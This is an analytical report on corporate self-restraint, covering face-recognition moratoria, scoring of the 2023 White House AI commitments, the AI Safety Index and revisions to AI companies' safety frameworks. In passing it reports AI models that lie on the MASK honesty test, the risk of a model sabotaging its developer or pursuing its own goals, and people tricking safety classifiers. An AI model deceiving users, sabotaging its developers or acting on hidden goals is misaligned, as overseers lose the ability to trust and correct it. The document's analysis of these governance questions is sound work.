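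On 10 June, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its face recognition service. The ACLU (2020), a civil liberties group, had campaigned for two years against its sale to police. Amazon had defended the sales until then. Khalili reports in *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech* that Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud division, told employees in 2018 that he felt positive about the service's value to customers, including the police.

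On 11 June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell face recognition to American police departments until the country had a law "grounded in human rights". The Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020) reported that Microsoft was not selling it to any of them at the time.

### What police sales were worth

IBM seems to have given up very little. According to The Jerusalem Post, CNBC reported that IBM's face recognition business brought in no significant revenue. Verdict also described the business as not particularly profitable, and IBM's image collection as too small to compete with those of its rivals.

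For Amazon, one customer's bill allows a rough estimate. A sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, paid about $700 to upload its first large batch of photos and then about $7 a month for its searches, according to the Daily Herald. That comes to $84 a year after the first payment. The United States has around 18,000 law enforcement agencies. If every one of them had paid the same, Amazon would have earned

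18,000 × $84 ≈ $1.5 million a year,

plus a single payment of about $12.6 million in setup fees. Amazon's total revenue in 2020 was $386 billion.

Large cities would have run many more searches, and police departments that used Rekognition might also have bought storage and other cloud services. But even if the average agency had paid a hundred times as much, the total would have been about $150 million, or 0.04 percent of Amazon's revenue. The number of police customers was also far below 18,000. Police Magazine's *ACLU Demands Amazon Stop Providing Facial Recognition Tool to Law Enforcement* (2018) named only two agencies that had signed up.

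Microsoft gave up no existing American police revenue in June 2020. Its best evidence of restraint is Smith's 2019 statement that it had turned down a real customer, a California law enforcement agency that wanted face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. Smith said the system would have made too many mistakes on women and minorities. But the account comes from Microsoft, the value of the sale is not public, and the risk of lawsuits over wrongful arrests could also have been a reason to refuse.

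### What happened afterward

Amazon extended its moratorium indefinitely in May 2021, without explanation. A few months earlier, Biometric Update had predicted that the company would resume selling to the police once Jassy became chief executive. The moratorium remains in the AWS service terms updated in May 2026.

Amazon's moratorium is narrower than the original announcement suggested. It covers only police departments' use of the face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and it allows searches for missing people. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* checked archived copies of the terms and found that the limit to criminal investigations first appeared about two weeks after the announcement. The current terms set conditions for other law enforcement agencies that use face comparison in criminal investigations, which suggests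 that Amazon does not apply the moratorium to all of them.

The FBI disclosed in 2024 that it was using Rekognition to find content such as weapons and nudity in images. Amazon denied that this broke the moratorium, and the disclosure does not show that the FBI was comparing faces. A former Amazon employee has alleged in a British lawsuit that the company sold face recognition to UK police, which Amazon also denies, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

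Amazon's promise about police never covered military customers. In November 2026 The Guardian reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs in early 2024 for analysis with Rekognition, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. Amazon's cloud division said it could not see what customers did with its services, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*. The upload did not break the promise, but it shows how little of the market the promise covered.

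IBM returned to part of the business. The Verge reported in 2023 that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with Britain's Home Office for a system that would match fingerprints and faces for police and immigration officers. IBM argued that this was consistent with its 2020 letter because the system was not general-purpose and did not carry out mass surveillance.

Microsoft later wrote its refusal into its product terms, and in 2024 it also barred American police departments from using its OpenAI service for face recognition. Congress has not passed the national law Microsoft was waiting for. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) reports that members were still trying to pass a moratorium on federal use in September 2026.

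Specialist vendors continued to sell face recognition to police. Cognitec, IDEMIA and NEC had supplied police systems before 2020, and Clearview AI, which built its database from photographs on the internet, kept signing police customers afterward. New vendors are still seeking customers. *Vendor pitches facial recognition layer for Flock camera data* (Kimery, 2026) describes a company that offers to add face recognition to footage from Flock, whose cameras read license plates for police.

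### Comparing companies by what they stood to lose

If companies held back because they had little profit to lose, those with the least at stake should have left the market first and most completely, and they should return when demand grows. If they held back because of a norm, they should stay out even as the stakes rise.

| Company | Stake in police face recognition in 2020 | Restraint | Later conduct |
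|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | No significant revenue | Dropped general-purpose products | Signed a £54.7 million contract in 2023 |
| Microsoft | No US police customers | Refused US police departments until a national law | Added the refusal to its terms |
| Amazon | A few known customers, very small fees | Paused police use for a year | Extended the pause, which still stands |
| Specialist vendors | A main line of business | None | Kept selling |

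IBM fits the missing-profit explanation best because it had little to lose, made the broadest exit and later came back for a large contract. The order of the announcements is much less useful as evidence, because all three came within four days and Microsoft, which had no police customers, announced last.

Lack of profit does not explain Amazon's timing. Police sales were as small in 2018, when the company defended them, as in June 2020, when it stopped them, but public disapproval had changed. If low revenue had been the only reason, Amazon would have been unlikely to stop them that particular week, so the timing favors disapproval over lack of profit by perhaps ten to one. The evidence against a third explanation, fear of new laws, is weaker because Amazon said that Congress seemed ready to act. Amazon kept the moratorium after that prospect faded, but it may still expect regulation or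 lawsuits. The evidence favors a norm over fear of new laws by no more than about two to one.

The specialist vendors had the most to lose and made no concession, which fits the missing-profit explanation, but they probably also faced a smaller normative cost. Amazon sells to the general public and employs many people who can leave for other jobs, whereas a company that sells mainly to governments has fewer customers who object. Either a high V or a low N could explain why the specialists kept selling, so comparing them with Amazon can't show which mattered more.

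Axon, the largest American seller of police body cameras, is a better comparison because it depends on police customers but came out against face recognition in 2019, before the protests. Government Technology's *Microsoft Joins Rising Chorus Against Facial Recognition* reports that Axon cited surveillance, accuracy and racial bias. Axon could still sell cameras without the feature, so it may have given up few sales. The Associated Press reported that in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list. Axon may have returned to face recognition because the technology had improved, demand had grown, or fewer people objected.

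Amazon does not publish Rekognition's revenue, and many of the specialist vendors are private companies. Without their figures, or a record of offers that Amazon turned down, outsiders cannot tell whether Amazon's financial incentive to sell face recognition to police grew between 2020 and 2026. If it did not grow, Amazon's six years of restraint show only that the norm held when very little money was at stake.

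## Scoring companies on their 2023 White House commitments

Amazon, IBM and Microsoft each wrote their own limits on face recognition in 2020, which makes the three companies hard to compare. In 2023 all three signed the same list of promises about AI. The Biden White House announced the list that July with seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including IBM, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

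The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments. The companies promised to:

- have staff and outside experts try to make their models do harmful things, a practice known as red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
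- mark audio and images that AI has generated
- publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests
- study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- use AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change

Some of these promises take real work, but none of them requires a company to give up a product. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the list does not specify how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could find an alarming ability in a model, report it, release the model anyway and still comply.

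The companies also helped write the list, so they could have steered it toward things they already did, as the United States tried to do in the acid rain negotiations. *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems and other safety commitments* (Diamond, 2023) describes a back-and-forth with the White House that began in May, and officials acknowledged that they had no means of enforcing the commitments.

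### The scores

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording from the original document. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company keeps weights in a secure environment, limits access to staff who need it, and has a program to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

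The average score was 52 percent according to the paper's abstract, but the 480 individual scores average 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent (four points out of 30), but it had signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper counts the data company Palantir among those 11 but gives it full marks in the table of individual scores. Based on that table, the average is 23 percent and ten companies scored zero.

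The highest average, 92 percent, was for marking audio and images. Half the companies had no models that produce either and received full credit by default.

### What a zero means

A company scored zero on an indicator whenever the researchers found no adequate public evidence. But only the commitment on reporting obliged companies to publish anything, so a company could honor the other seven without leaving public evidence and still score zero on them.

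A zero is stronger evidence that a company lacks a practice when the company would probably have publicized it. Suppose, for illustration, that a company with a program against insider threats would describe it publicly 30 percent of the time, while a company that red-teams its models would mention it 90 percent of the time. Starting from even odds that each practice exists, finding no public mention lowers the probability to 41 percent for the insider-threat program and 9 percent for red-teaming. A zero is therefore much weaker evidence of a broken commitment on security than on testing.

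Wang and colleagues accept that describing security in full could weaken it. But they point out that at least one company earned each of the three security points, so the others could probably disclose more without harm.

The researchers gave companies credit for helpful steps even where other conduct contradicted them, so a point earned can also mislead. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, yet Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that the company rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

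Some companies may also have committed to less than the scoring implies. Where the July commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful than any model then on the market, including GPT-4. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. Wang and colleagues scored each company's leading model at the end of 2024, whichever version the company had signed.

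### Compliance and effect

Even with perfect information about 2024, the scores would measure only compliance. The pledge's effect is the difference between a company's score and what it would have scored without signing. If OpenAI, which scored 83 percent, would have scored 80 percent anyway, the pledge added 3 percentage points. If Apple, which scored 13 percent, would have scored 3 percent anyway, the pledge added 10 points, so it could have changed the lowest-scoring company the most.

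Nobody measured the companies before the pledge, and some of what they later got credit for was not new. Diamond reports that most of the first seven signatories already did internal red-teaming when they signed. Six of the seven earned the point for it. The pledge may have encouraged them to keep testing, but it can't be why most of them started. Part of the evidence came from an automated search that covered each company's actions since the beginning of 2023, so it could include practices from up to six months before the pledge.

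Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed the commitments, so there is also no way to tell whether 53 percent is high. Non-signatories might have scored 20 percent or 50 percent.

The difference in scores between early and later signatories looks like a selection effect. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fit the commitments better.

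Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other companies. This is almost the same finding as the one about early signatories, because all six members were among the seven companies that signed early. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent, below the average for the September group. Signing early does not seem to have helped Inflection, though one company is weak evidence. Forum membership earned the six companies two points each for sharing information, but removing those two indicators only narrows the gap between members and the rest from 34 percentage points to 30.

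The members also build the most advanced models, which the commitments mainly covered. Several of the later signatories largely use other companies' models, so a promise to guard model weights had little to do with their business.

### Cheap promises and costly ones

If companies act only in their own interest, they should keep the promises that serve it and neglect the others. The scores published by Wang and colleagues make it possible to sort the indicators by whether each one serves a company's interest. The sorting below is this report's rough judgment, not theirs.

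Fourteen indicators describe actions that a company has good commercial reasons to take anyway. Internal red-teaming finds defects before customers do, and guarding model weights protects valuable property. Reporting a model's abilities is close to advertising, and listing forbidden uses helps limit liability. The group also includes joining a safety forum, stating suitable uses, doing safety and privacy research, protecting children, and the three indicators on public benefits and education.

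Twelve indicators require a company to give up something it may not get back. To pass one, it has to let outsiders test its models, cover every risk on the White House's list, share sensitive information with competitors or the government, pay for reports of flaws, publish unflattering results, or give a safety team real authority. The four indicators on marking audio and images belong to neither group, because half the companies passed them without doing anything.

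| Companies | Indicators that serve the company | Indicators that cost it something |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 57% | 36% |
| Six Frontier Model Forum members | 75% | 65% |
| Ten others | 46% | 19% |

Scores fall as indicators become more costly to meet, most steeply for companies outside the Forum. Some of the members' advantage on costly indicators comes from the two points for sharing information. Without those points, members score 58 percent on costly indicators, and the other companies' score stays at 19 percent.

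Weight security doesn't fit the pattern, because companies scored worst on it despite having obvious reasons to guard their most valuable property. Without the three security indicators, the average for self-serving practices would be 66 percent. The most likely explanation is that companies protect their weights to some degree but don't talk about it.

The exercise has several weaknesses. Some indicators could go in either group. Moving the two on rewards for reporting flaws barely changes the result, but counting the four on marking audio and images as costly would narrow the gap to 57 percent against 50. Costly indicators also tend to require more specific evidence. For example, only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for testing every listed risk, and a company that tested most of them got nothing.

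The points that companies earned for burdensome actions are the ones to check for a norm's effect, because direct self-interest explains those actions least well. But a company may also publish bad test results, for example, because it expects a law to require it or because large customers ask for them.

### The AI Safety Index

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a more recent set of grades. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies, including some that never signed the commitments, on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies, though not every expert graded every area. They used evidence available by June 3 and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the results.

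| Company | Grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Signed the White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes (as Google) |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The four signatories average 2.07 and the other five companies 0.64, but the gap is very weak evidence that the pledge had an effect. The White House began with leading American companies, while three of the other five are Chinese and one is French. Z.ai, xAI and Mistral, which are among those five, also signed a similar set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Finally, the index can't show whether signing makes a company safer, because five of its 37 indicators give companies points for signing or taking part in something,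 including the Seoul commitments and the institute's own survey.

The Future of Life Institute says it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, a problem that also affects the White House scores. Unlike the White House scoring, it doesn't grade how companies protect model weights, because they disclose too little about it.

Its finding about promises to pause is more useful because it compares each company's promises with its earlier ones. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, and some had made pausing depend on what competitors do. These changes in the companies' promises don't establish that any of them released a model it would previously have held back.

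Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* raises an objection to the panel. The institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

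A panel with this outlook may well grade harshly, but it seems less likely to have distorted the ranking of the leading companies. Leaving out the existential safety area, where the reviewers' views should matter most, doesn't change the order of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Wang and colleagues used a different method and ranked the four in the same order, except that OpenAI and Anthropic swapped places. But both rankings rely heavily on what companies publish, so they could share the same error.

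Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that publish their model weights for anyone to download and modify. It argued that its customers can build in the safety controls they need. The complaint is reasonable for some indicators, such as whether a developer stops customers from training the safeguards out of a model, which is very hard once they have the weights. But Mistral also lost points for having no published safety framework, and Meta has one despite releasing the weights of some of its most advanced models.

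### Dating each practice

To measure the pledge's effect, researchers would need to know when each practice began. They could return to the 480 scores, find the earliest evidence for every point, and compare how many practices companies adopted before and after the pledge. The "before" period should end in May 2023, when the negotiations began, because a company that expected to sign might have acted early.

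The different signing dates help only a little. The September group signed two months after the first, and setting up a testing program can take longer than that. Apple signed another ten months later, but it is a single company.

Comparing practices within the same companies would be more promising than comparing signatories with non-signatories. Researchers could compare the safety practices the pledge covered with similar ones it left out. For example, the pledge covered marking AI-generated audio and images but not text. If companies became more cautious in general, as they might under new managers, the change would affect both sets of practices and so drop out of the estimate.

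This method would fail if the companies had steered the negotiations toward practices they already planned to adopt, because the listed practices would then have spread faster than unlisted ones even without a pledge. Plans and budgets from before May 2023 would show whether this happened, but the companies would have to release them.

Timing alone can't establish a cause either. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing private information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The government created that institute after the pledge, so the agreements must also have come after it. But the companies may have agreed either to keep their promise or because a government body asked.

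Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on their actions about six months after signing, partly to clarify what they would have done without the pledge. Anthropic already keeps a web page that matches its actions to its commitments. If it and other companies also published when they approved each practice and the reason they recorded at the time, outsiders could begin to tell which promises changed the companies' behavior and which described what they already did.

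## Promises to pause at dangerous capability levels

The White House commitments did not specify what a company should do if a test found something alarming. Several companies have tried to decide this in advance by publishing safety frameworks, which are policies that call for safeguards, and sometimes a halt, when a model has dangerous abilities.

In most frameworks, the company describes how a model could contribute to a disaster, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its ordinary safeguards would no longer be enough, and tests its models during development and before release. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must add stronger protection against theft and misuse, and must wait if that protection isn't ready.

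*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and helped devise these policies, lists twelve companies with frameworks. Nine had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development. Many of the companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write a framework. Sixteen developers signed a list of commitments there, agreeing that "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

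The promise to pause is a much bigger commitment than anything on the White House list, because a company that keeps it could have to give up its main product. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons.

### Anthropic's policy, version by version

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Anthropic described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophe without adequate safeguards, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's comparison of the old and new texts.

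Anthropic lists every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on its website. Some versions have a link to a redline, a copy with the changes marked, but version 3.0, the rewrite that removed the promise to pause, does not.

| Version | Main changes | Anthropic's models at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Promised to pause if safeguards were not ready, except in an extreme emergency such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe | Claude 2, under ASL-2 |
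| 2.0, October 2024 | Widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, under ASL-2 |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below | Claude Opus 4, less than two months from release |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Required less protection against theft by insiders | Claude Opus 4, eight days from release under ASL-3 |
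| 3.0, February 2026 | Removed the pause promise and the lower of two thresholds for automated AI research | Claude Opus 4.6, close to that lower threshold |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Redefined the thresholds for automated research and new biological weapons, and stated that Anthropic remained free to pause | Models that may have crossed the research threshold by mid-July |

Some policy changes came after a company had trouble meeting the earlier version. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and version 2.0 of its policy extended the deadline to six months. Anthropic argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. That is a sensible reason, but the extension also made the company unlikely to miss the deadline again.

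On February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold would have required the company to explain in detail how it had dealt with the danger of a model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0 removed the threshold and left only a much higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one year.

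Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promised to delay if it had a clear lead in building AI that could greatly speed up research, or if it had strong evidence that every competitor near that level had contained the catastrophic risk. Delay would disadvantage Anthropic less than usual in either case, because it would have time to spare or its rivals would bear similar burdens. Neither promise applies in a close race against less careful companies, when the temptation to continue is strongest.

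Anthropic called the goals it still sets for itself "ambitious, yet achievable". It met one of them, launching a set of unconventional security projects, within six weeks. If a company chooses goals because it can achieve them, it will probably meet most of them, so its compliance is weak evidence that the goals constrain its behavior.

On July 8, in version 3.4, Anthropic again revised the higher research threshold. It would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up its research but other factors slowed it, leaving the overall pace unchanged. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of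 1.97, just short of the required 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Its policy then called for fuller records of its own research, security projects, tests of its models' behavior and outside review of its risk reports, but not for a pause. Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models that month (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), though it was no longer bound by a promise to do so.

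### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic's policy in May 2025 allowed it to release a model that had passed the weapons threshold only if ASL-3 safeguards were in place. Anthropic first applied those safeguards that month, to Claude Opus 4. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had not established that the model was dangerous, but could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Holden Karnofsky had worked with METR on the idea of such policies in 2023, then joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0.

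The safeguards took a lot of work across Anthropic. To prevent misuse, the company relied on classifiers, separate programs that check conversations and block those about weapons. It had to build them into its products, keep them cheap to run, and make sure that partners selling its models used them too. The classifiers also blocked some harmless requests, so staff had to handle complaints and decide which customers to exempt. To prevent theft, the company limited how much data could leave its systems, which makes a model's weights harder to steal because they fill very large files.

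Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy. He thinks it worked partly because companies are embarrassed to fall short of standards they have published. That embarrassment is part of N, the penalty a norm adds. Karnofsky helped invent these policies, which gives him a reason to call them a success. But he made the claim while arguing that the old policy had serious faults, and he is unsure that the result justified the effort. No law on safety frameworks was in force yet, though the European Union's was coming. Anthropic might also have built weaker safeguards anyway to reassure business customers. A rough estimate is that Karnofsky would be about three times as likely to say this if the policy made a difference as he would be if Anthropic would have done the same without it.

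The effect was still much smaller than a pause. Anthropic released the model with extra costs attached, after easing two requirements.

On March 31, Anthropic dropped its requirement to define tests for ASL-4 before building an ASL-3 model. On May 14, it narrowed its requirement to protect models from theft. Until then, it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people its security had to stop. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a foreign state. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that large numbers of people were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking the classifiers.

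That argument makes sense for weapons made by amateurs. But Karnofsky recalls that some people thought Anthropic was aiming to stop even skilled employees with access to the weights, which he calls unrealistic in the time available. If that reading was correct, Anthropic would have had to delay Claude Opus 4 or break its policy had it not revised the requirement eight days before the release. The timing alone is weak evidence that Anthropic lowered the standard to pass, because staff read a requirement most closely just before they have to meet it, and would find honest mistakes then too.

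### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Karnofsky had pushed for a new policy for about a year before version 3.0. The next safety levels would probably have required Anthropic to protect its models from hackers working for governments. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or limiting the company's products in ways that would have much the same effect.

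He does not think such a pause would make the world safer if other developers carried on. He also does not expect it to alarm governments into acting, because the evidence is likely to stay ambiguous for a long time. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, and after a well-funded randomized trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk from its models was high. He argues that a company pausing on such evidence would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm.

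Karnofsky's other reason is that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as quoted in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. But a company that judges its own models can avoid a pause by deciding that they are just below the threshold, and to outsiders it will appear to be following its rules. A long record of models that never reach a threshold is therefore weak evidence of restraint unless someone independent has tested them.

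In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies' scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". According to Gallagher's summary, they reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power, who pay for training runs that cost billions, will not tolerate promises that cut into returns.

A pause could cost a company enough revenue to tempt it to break its promise. Gallagher cites reports from early 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. If pausing for a year had cost the company a quarter of that, the loss would have been about $5 billion, more than 3,000 times the estimate for Amazon's sales of face recognition to police.

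Hermle and Leicht were right about the pause promise, but not about the whole policy. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards, which were already in place and had become part of its normal costs. It also dropped the promise before it had to choose between pausing and breaking it. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it stopped while careless rivals went ahead, "has not yet arisen".

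Both accounts predict that Anthropic would drop the pause, so that decision doesn't help to choose between them. Anthropic's removal of the lower research threshold helps a little. That threshold required a detailed explanation of why a model is unlikely to sabotage its developer. Such an explanation is useful whatever rivals do, so Karnofsky's argument about competition gives no reason to stop requiring it. Hermle and Leicht's argument does, if the explanation had become hard to write. But Anthropic's risk reports now include some of the same material, which makes the removal weaker evidence for their account. Karnofsky also has a financial interest in the company through his marriage, as a reader pointed out in a comment on his post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write.

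### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the remaining risk was medium or lower, and to continue developing one only if the risk was high or lower. The second version, from April 2025, has two thresholds. Models rated High need strong safeguards before release, and models rated Critical also need them during development.

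The second version also allows OpenAI to loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

OpenAI added the clause about two months after reporting that its deep research tool was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It therefore gave itself a way out of the safeguards shortly before it expected to need them. But it put the safeguards in place when it rated ChatGPT agent High in July 2025. Complying despite having a way out is better evidence of constraint than complying without one, although the safeguards were also a small sacrifice compared with withholding the product.

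Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In its first framework, from May 2024, it planned to pause development or release, or take other precautions, if a model was about to reach one before safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it added that its own adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Later that year it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its early warning threshold for cyberattack skills.

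By the spring of 2025, all three companies had written policies that let a competitor's conduct excuse their own, and the AI Safety Index found further weakening by July 2026. Such conditions undermine a promise more quickly than they may appear to. Suppose a company has five rivals, and each has a 90 percent chance of keeping equivalent safeguards. If their choices are independent, the chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, which leaves a 41 percent chance that the company has its excuse.

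### Rewriting a rule instead of breaking it

This history can be read in two compatible ways. One is that a rule never constrained a company if the company rewrote it as it began to bind. The other is that the rewriting is evidence that the company was reluctant to break its word, because otherwise it would not have bothered to change the text first.

Let T be the temptation, V − C. Let N_b be the cost of the disapproval a company would face for breaking its rule, and N_r the cost of the disapproval for rewriting the rule and then going ahead. The company gains nothing by holding back, T − N_b by breaking the rule and T − N_r by rewriting it. It holds back only if

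T ≤ N_b and T ≤ N_r.

The rule is therefore only as strong as the smaller of two losses, the one from breaking it (N_b) and the one from rewriting it (N_r). If T = 70, N_b = 100 and N_r = 20, breaking the rule would leave the company 30 worse off and rewriting it would leave the company 50 better off, so the company will rewrite the rule rather than break it.

The reaction to version 3.0 suggests that N_r was above zero. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one critic said Anthropic had broken "a meaningful promise" on which people had based career decisions. Another reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what,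 but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression.

By Jurkovich's standard, such reactions are evidence of a norm, at least among people who work on AI safety. They also show the norm's limits, since Williams and Freund worried less than others about the change partly because they had never thought a pause was likely.

Anthropic rewrote its policy openly, which is some evidence that N_b was higher still. It could have attracted less attention by using the exception in the old policy or deciding that its models were below the threshold. If Anthropic expected a breach to do it serious harm, the probability of an open rewrite might be 0.6. Otherwise, the probability might still be 0.3, because Anthropic had already promised, in its own policy and at Seoul, to publish any changes. These guesses give a likelihood ratio of only 2.

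The promise probably made an outright breach unattractive, but it did not stop Anthropic from building more capable models. Eisenhower also wanted to weaken a norm before acting against it. He could not change the nuclear taboo by himself because it consisted of other people's expectations, whereas Anthropic's board can change the company's policy whenever it likes.

Anthropic responded to criticism of version 3.0 by clarifying in April 2026 that it remained free to pause in situations the policy did not cover. By July it had added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. A promise to consider pausing is almost impossible to break, so the addition is better evidence that Anthropic cared about the criticism than that it would pause.

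### How companies explain their exceptions

Companies have also released models without changing their frameworks, and their explanations can be sorted with a scheme from political science. Jennifer Dixon studied how governments resist a norm while using its own language to make their conduct look less like a violation. In *Rhetorical Adaptation and Resistance to International Norms* (2017), she traced six decades of Turkish statements about the Armenian genocide and distinguished disregard, avoidance, interpretation and signaling. For safety frameworks, workable definitions would be these:

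| Response | What the company does | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Acts as though it had no rule to follow | xAI published a full framework six months after its own deadline |
| Avoidance | Argues that the rule does not cover this case | xAI on Grok Code Fast 1, and Google on Deep Think |
| Interpretation | Reads the rule so that its conduct complies | OpenAI on GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Signaling | Supports the rule's aim without doing what the rule required | Anthropic on version 3.0 |

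Most of these examples come from Gallagher, who writes for The Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety policies. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time, and said the limit did not apply to a model for writing code.

Google's framework calls for new safety tests when an update makes a model materially more capable. In February 2026, Google released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its tests of the older model covered the new version, then added that it had done further tests. The second answer is closer to signaling, which shows that a company's explanations can move between categories within days.

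The same month, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity. Critics argued that the rating called for safeguards against the model acting on goals of its own. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Two outside analysts, Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear.

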